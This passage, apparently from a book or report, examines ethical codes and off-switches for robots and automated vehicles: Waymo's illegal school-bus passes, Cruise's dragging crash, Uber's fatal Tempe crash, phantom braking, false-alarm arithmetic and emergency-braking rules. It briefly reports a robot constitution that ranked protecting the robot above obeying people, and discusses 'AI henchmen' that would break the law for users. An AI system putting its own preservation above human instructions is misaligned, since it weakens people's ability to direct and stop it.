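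The emotional switch is also a weak safeguard against dependence because the user has to operate it. Someone attached to a robot's affection is probably the person least likely to turn it off. The switch would work better for a user who finds the affection annoying, or for a relative worried about it.

Turning off the emotional mode leaves the robot's body running. News coverage of the ethics draft doesn't mention any requirement for a way to physically stop the robot. Such a requirement might fit better in one of the eight companion standards the industry ministry has planned, which include mechanical and electrical safety. China's science ministry addressed stopping robots in separate guidelines on 30 November. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers should provide for manual intervention, so that people can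 suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation. These are guidelines for research and development, whereas the industry ministry's standard would be mandatory.

### Who should write the code

A company knows its own robots best and can write rules to fit them. Ahn and colleagues wrote AutoRT's constitution to suit robots that had one arm and could lift about as much as a book. But a company also writes rules for its own purposes. AutoRT's constitution ranked protecting the robot above obeying people, and the office workers who shared corridors with the robots had no formal say in it.

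A model that generates rules can describe far more possible accidents than a small team can, which makes it useful for finding gaps. It is less suitable as the final author because its rules depend on the scenes it starts from and on what it classifies as dangerous, and because nobody is answerable for a rule unless a person has adopted it. Sermanet and colleagues agree that people should have the final say and should adapt the rules to each place and culture.

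A ministry can bind every manufacturer and punish those who don't comply, which gives some protection to people who did not choose the robot. It can also forbid profitable conduct, such as making lonely customers dependent on a product. But the three manufacturers helping to draft China's standard have an interest in keeping that rule weak, and care-home residents and their families have only one week to respond. The ministry's code will also be the slowest to correct, because a mistake in a national standard may remain until the next revision, while a company can delete a bad rule from a prompt the same afternoon.

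## Driverless taxis that break traffic law

Driverless taxis must follow traffic law, a code that legislators wrote for human drivers and that police and courts already enforce. Yet in Austin, Texas, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, kept illegally passing stopped school buses for months after the company learned of the problem, and nobody took them off the road.

### Waymo and the school buses

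On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board pulled out of a side street in Atlanta and encountered a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) was based on only one media report, but the agency thought earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

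The news from Atlanta led Austin's school district to review video from its own bus cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the bus drivers had reported nothing, but the footage showed Waymos passing stopped buses from the first week of classes in August. By 20 November the district had found 19 violations, which it listed in a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to say it had updated its software.

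The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Atlanta's school district also asked for a pause (Education Week, 2026). Waymo agreed to recall the software but refused to suspend service, because it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

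Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December, explains the fault. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. As a result, the program sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus, and the car drove off. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but took none off the road, since Waymo had finished installing the fix on 17 November.

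In December Waymo tested two cars for four hours with seven school buses borrowed from the district, but two or three more violations followed, according to an official interviewed for *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

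The car was already stopped in its safe state, and the human assistant's wrong answer led it to drive on. A wrong "Yes" would have been much less serious, because the car would only have waited another minute unnecessarily. A sensible design would therefore let one assistant's answer keep the car stopped but require more, perhaps a second assistant's agreement, before it drove on.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knew of came after the fix. Austin's 25 tickets alone can't explain this, because at least 14 were for violations before the company's letter of 5 November 2025. NHTSA is probably also counting incidents from elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents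 It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on NHTSA's filing, reports that the agency has kept the total confidential.

Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it.

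### Were the cars worse than people?

Waymo's comparison with human drivers could well be true. Ekbatani reports that all 519 of Austin's buses carry cameras, which record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24 by mid-January are a tiny share of that. On 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. But these counts don't establish how Waymo's rate of illegal passes compares with that of human drivers, because neither side has published how often a Waymo met a stopped bus and waited properly.

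The district complained instead that Waymos kept repeating violations. It saw 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it installed the cameras, and an official attributes the drop since then to fewer repeat offenders. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket to one Waymo does not change how the others drive unless the company rewrites the software. A rewrite changes the whole fleet within days, which tickets could not do with human drivers.

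### Who could have stopped the cars

The school district had the video but no power to halt Waymo's operations. It could write tickets, and Waymo paid each of them on time. The city could not act either, because in 2017 Texas banned cities from regulating driverless cars. The state itself did not require companies to get authorisation to carry passengers without a driver until the end of May 2026. NHTSA knew of the district's demand within days. In an email on 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs its Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those hours or planned to, but did not order it to stop.

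That left Waymo, which had both the evidence and the means to act. Its engineers identified the fault in October, and its safety committee approved a fix on the 30th. For the next 18 days, some of its cars carried passengers around Austin with the fault, at hours when the company knew school buses were running. A pause for those 18 days would have been easy to justify, even for someone who accepts the comparison with human drivers.

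For *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. In most cases of physical harm where a stop was possible but nobody made one, the missing element was the technical ability to stop the system. Austin was different because Waymo could have withdrawn its cars with a command, but nobody outside the company had the authority to require it.

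The district's proposed trigger would have idled every Waymo for more than eight hours each school day to prevent about one and a half violations a week, so nearly all of the stopped journeys would have been false alarms. A false alarm does little harm, since the passenger can take another taxi, while a missed violation could kill a child. The condition for restarting was harder to defend, because no driver can guarantee obedience to the law. The district would have done better to ask for a set number of encounters with stopped buses without a violation.

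### The school-bus rule in temporal logic

A program that checks a car's conduct needs the law in an exact form. Researchers often use temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at which times. Under the Texas Transportation Code, a driver who meets a school bus that is loading or unloading students with its signal on must stop before reaching it. The driver may not go on until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals to proceed, or the signal is no longer on. Leaving aside an exception for divided roads, two lines can express this:

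G (a → (¬p W r))

G ((a ∧ s) → (s W r))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment |
| → | If the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| ¬ | Not |
| ∧ | And |
| W | The left side stays true until the right side becomes true, or for ever if it never does |
| a | The car is approaching a stopped school bus with its signal on |
| p | The car is passing the bus |
| s | The car is stationary |
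| r | The bus has moved off, its driver has signalled to proceed, or its signal is off |

The first line forbids the car to pass the bus before the car is free to go. The second requires a stopped car to stay stopped. The Austin official told Ekbatani that the Waymos treated a school bus like a stop sign. A car that stops and then drives past the bus breaks both lines, but it breaks the second as soon as it starts to move. A runtime monitor that checked the second line could therefore brake the car before it reached the bus.

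Each of the lower-case letters requires programmers to choose a number. For "stationary", they must choose a maximum speed. The first known case in Waymo's recall report is a car that slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. If "stationary" means zero, the second line never applied to that car, and the monitor would have reported a violation only once the car was passing the bus. The signal is a flashing light that is dark for part of every second, so programmers must also choose how long it has to stay dark before it counts as off. The symbol W means that if a bus breaks down with its signal on and its driver doesn't wave the traffic past, the car must wait for ever.

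As with Arkin's governor, the logic is only as reliable as the statements fed into it. When the assistant in Michigan answered "No", a became false, so a monitor that relied on the same answer would have found no violation.

Other traffic rules leave more to the programmer. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows or stops. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned this and other motorway rules into formulas. The usual calculation of a safe gap is

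gap ≥ vt + v²/2b − u²/2c

where v is the follower's speed, u the speed of the vehicle ahead, t the follower's reaction time, and b and c the hardest braking of the follower and the vehicle ahead. If both travel at 30 metres per second and brake equally well, only the reaction time matters. A computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs 9 metres, and a person who takes a second needs 30. If the follower can brake at only 6 metres per second squared and the vehicle ahead at 8, the gap has to be about 19 metres longer. The convention supplies none of these values, so whoever picks them decides which cars are breaking the law.

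### Why a car can't halt at every violation

The obvious off-switch for rules in this form, one that halts the car as soon as any formula becomes false, would be dangerous. If another driver cuts in ahead of a taxi on a motorway, the gap becomes too short through no fault of the taxi, and stopping in the lane would risk a crash from behind. Maierhofer and colleagues give the following car a short time to restore the gap in this case.

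Some violations are the right thing to do. If a delivery lorry blocks a street with a solid centre line, a sensible driver checks for oncoming traffic and crosses the line. A taxi that never crossed it would be stuck behind the lorry and hold up the cars behind. Rules can also conflict, as when the faulty Waymo software treated waiting for the bus as obstructing it.

A stopped car can do harm even when it has broken no rule. On 1 March 2026, after a gunman killed three people in downtown Austin, a Waymo blocked the street and forced an ambulance heading to the scene to take another route. The Texas Tribune reports that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a garage within two minutes of arriving, and that officials saw no significant effect on the response. Police could move the car quickly because they had training and a way to take over the controls.

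### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to handle conflicts between rules. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule scores every possible path of the car by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. One path is better than another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a rule of higher priority.

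Consider a rulebook with four rules, from most to least important:

1. Do not hit anyone.
2. Stay stopped for a school bus.
3. Do not block traffic.
4. Do not cross a solid line.

| Situation | Waiting breaks | Driving on breaks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus loading students | Rule 3 | Rule 2 | Wait |
| Lorry in the way, other lane clear | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Drive on |
| Lorry in the way, traffic coming | Rule 3 | Rules 1 and 4 | Wait |

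Waymo describes its remedy as new software that no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

Censi and colleagues also allow some rules to remain unranked against each other, so a regulator could set the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to the manufacturer. This seems a good division of labour, since traffic codes rarely specify which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

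But strict ranking can produce silly results. Under the rulebook above, delaying the car behind by one second is worse than driving a hundred metres on the wrong side of an empty road. The designer can prevent this by counting a delay as blocking only after, say, 20 seconds, but the law doesn't specify that number either. Like the Andersons' GenEth, a rulebook also sets no minimum standard.

The ranks could still help set the trigger for an off-switch. A company might log violations of the lowest rules, review repeated violations of the middle ones, and withdraw a car from service after a single violation of the top two. In Austin, that policy would have taken cars out of service starting in September 2025.

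### Should obedience to law be a design requirement?

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make a much broader proposal in *Law-Following AI*, arguing that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when users instruct them to break it. They are mainly concerned with software agents that can do most of what a person can do at a computer. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal only to their users and so would commit crimes whenever this served the users' goals.

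O'Keefe and colleagues argue that laws work on people partly because people fear punishment, and software doesn't. Punishing the user or the developer afterwards helps, but the user may be hard to trace or unable to pay, and may have taken care not to know what the agent was doing. Human employees can also refuse an unlawful order. Governments would lose that check if they replaced officials with obedient software, so O'Keefe and colleagues think the requirement matters most for agents that exercise state power. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights.

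The Austin case gives some support to the point about deterrence. Bot Mutiny cites a fine of $300 per ticket, so 25 tickets come to $7,500, which is too little to influence a company of Waymo's size. But the case also shows the limits of the proposal. A duty to design for obedience is aimed at agents that would follow unlawful orders, and it does less to prevent violations by agents that try to comply and fail. Nobody told the cars to pass school buses, and Waymo had tried to build cars that would stop.

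Other objections concern the content of the law. A taxi that followed every traffic rule literally would stay behind the lorry, and most societies rely on police officers to overlook harmless violations. Some laws are unjust, and an agent that could never break them would make a tyrant's orders easier to enforce. Many crimes also depend on what the offender intended, which is hard to establish for a program. O'Keefe and colleagues don't ask agents to obey every law, and they leave open which ones to include. That answers the objection about trivial rules, but somebody still has to choose the laws, much as a rulebook's designer has to rank its rules.

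Texas now has a modest version of the requirement. To get state authorisation, a company must certify in writing that its vehicles are "capable of operating in compliance with applicable traffic and motor vehicle laws", The Texas Tribune reports. A car that waits for 99 stopped school buses and passes the hundredth is arguably capable of compliance, so the rule would be stronger if it set a maximum failure rate.

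### Notices for cars without drivers

Police in California found early on that their usual methods depend on a car having a driver. In April 2022, officers in San Francisco stopped an empty car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, because its headlights were off. After an officer walked up and tried the door, the car drove across the junction and stopped again with its hazard lights on. Cruise said the car had moved to a safer place, and the officers issued no ticket. In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could only report it to the company, because there was no driver to cite.

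From July 2026, under California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but the department can use it as evidence for restricting or suspending the company's permit. The law also lets emergency services send a message that closes an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Such an order might have kept the Waymo out of the ambulance's way in Austin, provided someone had time to send it.

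The department had already used its power over permits against Cruise. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over to the kerb after a side impact, so the car set off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

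Cruise's engineers had designed the car to treat the roadside as its safe state. That is usually right, but with a woman under the car, the only safe action was to stay still. The software could not detect her, so it followed the usual rule and headed for the roadside.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise first showed it a video that ended before the car began to pull over. Cruise disputed this, but halted its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

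California could stop a company's whole fleet, but it relied on that company for evidence. In Austin, nobody outside Waymo used such a power, but the school district had its own cameras on every bus. Waymo therefore couldn't deny the violations, though it could dispute how dangerous they were.

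## Emergency braking in cars: missed dangers against false alarms

California's regulators took weeks to stop Cruise's taxis, but an automatic brake must act within a second or two, without waiting for a human decision. Its ethical code is a single rule, to avoid collisions, and its off-switch works through the car's ordinary brakes. Most of the difficulty is in setting the trigger so that the car brakes for a person crossing a dark road but doesn't brake hard for shadows.

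### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

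| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
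| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
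| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a bicycle would travel along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

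Uber had also added the one-second delay on purpose. Its software defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² each second. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms causing needless extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact.

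After the delay, the software braked up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency brake.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked at its limit of 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39. But Uber's limit on how quickly the braking could build up would have kept the impact above 30 mph even without the delay. To stop in time within both limits, the car would have had to start braking a little more than two seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that a bicycle would stay in the next lane. The errors in classification and prediction therefore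 mattered more than the delay.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable. It also left the Volvo's own emergency braking system on. Uber said the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). But its engineers already knew the details of the crash when they made the changes, and the figure doesn't measure how often the new software would brake unnecessarily.

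### Cars that brake for nothing

Drivers call the opposite failure phantom braking. NHTSA has investigated it in several models:

| Vehicles | Number | Complaints to NHTSA | Alleged crashes, including manufacturers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | about 3 million | 1,294 | 47 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–22, and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 106 | 3 |

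NHTSA opened its Tesla investigation in February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022), and closed it on 29 June 2026. The closing report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts about 25,900 reports, including those from Tesla's own records. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds although the lane ahead was empty, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The fault was in the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, not in the emergency brake. NHTSA required nothing of Tesla because it found no collisions and little hazard, but it added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

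NHTSA began investigating inadvertent automatic emergency braking in the Honda CR-V and Accord in February 2022, with 278 complaints and six reported crashes. When it upgraded the investigation in April 2024, the reports included 93 incidents with injuries. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a similar analysis of the Insight and Passport, opened in January 2025. In both cases, Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits, while many owners said dealers had told them such braking was normal.

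Tesla owners complained to NHTSA about false alarms roughly four times as often per car as owners of the Honda CR-V and Accord, yet only the Hondas had alleged crashes. This is probably because the Teslas slowed less abruptly and their drivers usually cancelled the slowdown by pressing the accelerator. The number of false alarms is therefore a poor measure of the harm they do. Complaints are also a poor measure of the number of false alarms, since most drivers never complain and publicity prompts others to. NHTSA noticed that Tesla complaints rose around the time of a recall and news reports.

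### Why most alarms are false

Real emergencies are so rare that even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of the moments a car's software checks is a real danger. Suppose also that the detector catches 99% of dangers and wrongly fires in 0.1% of safe moments. These figures are invented, but they show the effect. A million checks will include:

- 10 real dangers, of which the detector catches 9.9
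- 999,990 safe moments, in which it fires about 1,000 times

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. In general,

probability that an alarm is real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate of danger, d the share of dangers that the detector catches and f the share of safe moments in which it fires. The same arithmetic gave Arkin's governor its trouble with a few fighters among many civilians, and it applies to the classifiers that screen requests to AI models.

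A better detection rate would hardly change the result. Catching every danger would add only one true alarm in ten million checks. Cutting f, the error rate in safe moments, to a tenth would prevent 9,000 false alarms over the same number of checks. For half of all alarms to be real, f has to fall to about 1 in 100,000, the same as the base rate.

A car that made ten checks a second would make a million in 28 hours of driving. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean one false alarm every 100 seconds on average. The alarms would come in bursts, because a shadow that fools one check will probably fool the next. Few people would keep such a car, so a detector sold to the public has to raise far fewer false alarms than this one.

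### When a stop is worth its cost

Automatic braking may be worthwhile even when most of a detector's alarms are false, because a needless stop is much less bad than a death. Let p be the probability of harm given the sensor measurements, F the loss from a needless stop, and M the loss from a missed danger.

If the car stops, it pays F only when there was no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it carries on, it pays M only when the danger was real, so its expected cost is pM. Stopping is better when

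pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. When the detector above raises an alarm, the probability of harm is about 1%, so the car should brake at every alarm even though 99 in 100 are false. It should ignore the alarms only if a miss is less than about 101 times as bad as a needless stop.

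The derivation assumes that stopping always prevents the harm. If it prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the threshold becomes F/(F + eM). Braking late in Tempe could not have prevented all the harm, but it could have slowed the impact. Uber's software braked hard only if that could avoid the collision entirely, which amounts to setting e to zero once a collision is unavoidable. The threshold is then 1, which no probability can exceed. With a more realistic e, the car would have braked as hard as it could.

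The simple formula also assumes that stopping is safe, which it may not be on a busy motorway. F should include the expected harm from a crash from behind. If one needless stop in 10,000 caused a crash as bad as a miss, F would be at least M/10,000, even if the passengers did not mind the jolt. A car that can detect how closely another vehicle is following should therefore use a higher threshold for braking when one is near. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a necessary stop can cause the same kind of crash.

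Someone still has to choose F and M, and the two kinds of error harm different people. Needless stops affect passengers and following drivers, while a missed danger may hurt a pedestrian who has bought nothing from the manufacturer. A company that listened only to its customers would therefore set M too low.

A well-chosen braking threshold does not help if p, the estimated probability of a collision, is wrong. Until 1.2 seconds before the impact in Tempe, Uber's software predicted that the car would not hit Herzberg, so a lower threshold would have made no difference.

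### What agreement between sensors buys

Engineers can reduce false alarms without accepting more misses by requiring several detectors to agree. With three independent detectors of the quality described above, and a rule that the car brakes when at least two of them fire, the rates are:

false alarms = 3f²(1 − f) + f³

dangers caught = 3d²(1 − d) + d³

The first term in each line covers the three ways in which exactly two detectors can fire, and the second covers all three firing together. With f at 0.001 and d at 0.99, two of three does better than a single detector on both counts:

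| The car brakes when | Dangers caught | False alarms per million safe moments |
|---|---|---|
| A single detector fires | 99% | 1,000 |
| Any one of three fires | 99.9999% | 2,997 |
| Two of three fire | 99.97% | 3 |
| All three fire | 97.03% | 0.001 |

A million checks would now produce about 10 true alarms and 3 false ones, so roughly three in four alarms would be real.

These figures assume that the detectors make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a flaw in shared software. Voting cannot remove these 100 false alarms per million, so the total rises from 3 to about 102. If a tenth of the misses are also shared, detection falls to about 99.88%. Adding a fourth or fifth detector with the same flaw would not remove the shared errors.

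Uber's car combined readings from its radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, into one classification of Herzberg and one prediction of her path. The three types of sensor were therefore not independent checks, and a mistaken assumption about where people cross the road affected both results. The Volvo's own emergency brake, which had separate software, would have been a more independent check.

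Different kinds of sensor tend to fail for different reasons. A camera can mistake a shadow for an obstacle, but a shadow does not reflect radar. Radar gets a strong echo from a steel plate in the road, which looks flat to a camera. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data on phantom braking was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing radar may therefore have contributed to the problem, but a second kind of sensor may not be the only remedy. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and the number of reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

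### Warn, slow or stop

A car does not have to choose between full braking and nothing. It can warn the driver, slow down a little or stop, and each response can have its own trigger. Suppose a miss costs 10,000 units and the responses have these invented costs and benefits:

| Response | Cost if needless | Share of harm it prevents | Best choice when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 1 | 50% | 0.02% |
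| Slow | 10 | 80% | 0.3% |
| Stop | 100 | 100% | 4.3% |

Each threshold is the point above which the extra harm prevented outweighs the extra loss from a false alarm. Slowing, for example, prevents another 30% of the harm (3,000 units) but adds 9 units to the loss from a false alarm. It is better than a warning when 3,000p exceeds 9(1 − p), which happens when p is above about 0.3%.

A car that could only stop or carry on would brake hard at any probability above 1%. A car that also has milder responses reacts at a much lower probability but does not brake hard until 4.3%, so it can start dealing with danger earlier and make fewer violent stops. In Tempe, slowing slightly for an object that the software kept reclassifying would have delayed the car by a few seconds and given it more time to identify the object.

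A system can also reduce false alarms by waiting for confirmation, for example by requiring the detector to fire on several checks in a row. This removes brief errors, such as a single bad camera frame, but not errors caused by a shadow that stays in view. But waiting lengthens the stopping distance. At 45 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop, and a one-second delay adds about 20 metres, raising the total to 49.

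The length of a delay should therefore depend on how much time is left. A car has time to check an object 100 metres away, but Uber's software waited the same full second for a person 22 metres away. A car can also begin to slow while it checks, and release the brakes if the alarm proves false. Uber's software neither slowed the car nor alerted the operator during its delay. An alert at the start might not have been enough, because the operator looked up about a second before the impact but did not begin to steer until 0.02 seconds before it.

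### Alarms that people ignore

A driver who has heard a hundred warnings and found one real danger has good reason to expect the next warning to be false. This is alarm fatigue, and it weakens any system that relies on a human response, because a warning protects people only if the detector catches the danger and the driver reacts. If a detector catches 99% of dangers but the driver has come to ignore half the warnings, the two together deal with fewer than 50%. If it catches only 90% but the driver heeds nine warnings in ten, they deal with 81%.

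F should therefore include how much each false alarm reduces the effectiveness of the next real one. The simple threshold leaves this out because it treats every decision as separate, so it will tend to lead to too many warnings.

Automatic braking avoids part of the problem because the car stops without waiting for the driver. But Tesla drivers usually overrode phantom braking with the accelerator, and a driver who gets used to overriding needless stops may also override a necessary one. Honda owners whose dealer told them that needless braking was normal had little reason to take the next warning seriously.

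People also switch off systems that interrupt them. Engineers can do this for everyone in the car, as Uber's did in part with the one-second delay. The US rule on automatic emergency braking forbids manufacturers to give drivers a control that turns the system off, with exceptions for police vehicles and for modes such as towing. The system must normally come back on whenever the driver restarts the car. The ban keeps automatic braking working, but it cannot make drivers heed warnings they have learned to distrust.

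### How the US rule tests for false alarms

NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, available in the eCFR, the government's online text, covers new vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded. Automatic braking must work at speeds up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. In track tests, the car must warn the driver and then brake in time to avoid touching the obstacle, though it may skip the warning for a vehicle ahead when adaptive cruise control is on.

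Two tests check for needless braking, both at 80 km/h (50 mph). In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. Testers run each test with and without pressing the brake pedal. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration, about 5.5 mph per second, to any braking by the driver.

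The tests catch two well-understood mistakes but leave out most of what owners complain about. Testers work in daylight on a dry, nearly level track, with no bridges or signs overhead and no low sun ahead. The rule doesn't require tests with the shadows that Tesla owners described, or at speeds near 90 mph, where the brake must also work. A car that lost 10 mph over three seconds would stay under the limit. The rule also restricts only braking, so a car that sounded a false warning at every steel plate would pass.

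A few runs can't measure a low error rate either. A car that braked needlessly at one steel plate in a hundred would pass a single run 99% of the time. The rule's tests for misses are much more thorough. They use stopped, slow and braking vehicles, and pedestrians who cross from either side, stand still or walk along the road, some of them in the dark. A manufacturer that cares mainly about passing will therefore prefer to err toward a trigger that is too sensitive.

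Carmakers have objected to the rule from the start. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) quotes John Bozzella, president of the carmakers' trade group, as saying it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries. It left the rule largely unchanged in November 2024, and the trade group sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

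On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed to move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (NHTSA) explains that in early tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The proposal is not yet final. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, for the car site The Drive, Jerry Perez (2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. The group also found it odd that the same department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic brakes.

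New cars will still have automatic brakes despite the delay. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, an institute that crash-tests cars, reports that 20 manufacturers have now met a voluntary promise to fit them to nearly all vehicles in the same weight range. The rule would add a minimum standard of performance. NHTSA is also asking for data on needless braking and the risks of unexpected stops. With enough data, the agency could add a limit on false activations per million miles of ordinary driving, which would be much harder to meet than the tests with a steel plate and two parked cars.

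## The emergency stop, from factory arms to humanoid robots

An automatic brake has to detect danger by itself, but an emergency stop, such as the red button on a factory robot, relies on a person nearby to decide that something is wrong. The machine only has to detect the press and stop, without checking anything against a code. This works well for a robot arm bolted to the floor, because cutting its power makes it safe. A humanoid robot falls over when it loses power, so engineers have to find another way to stop it.

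ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires that the stop be "initiated by a single human action" and override all other functions, as quoted by Perez. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises the 2006 edition, the standard also calls for a red button on a yellow background and protection against accidental presses. The button is a backup to the main protection, which is usually a fence or a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening that stops the robot when somebody interrupts a beam.

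### What makes a stop reliable

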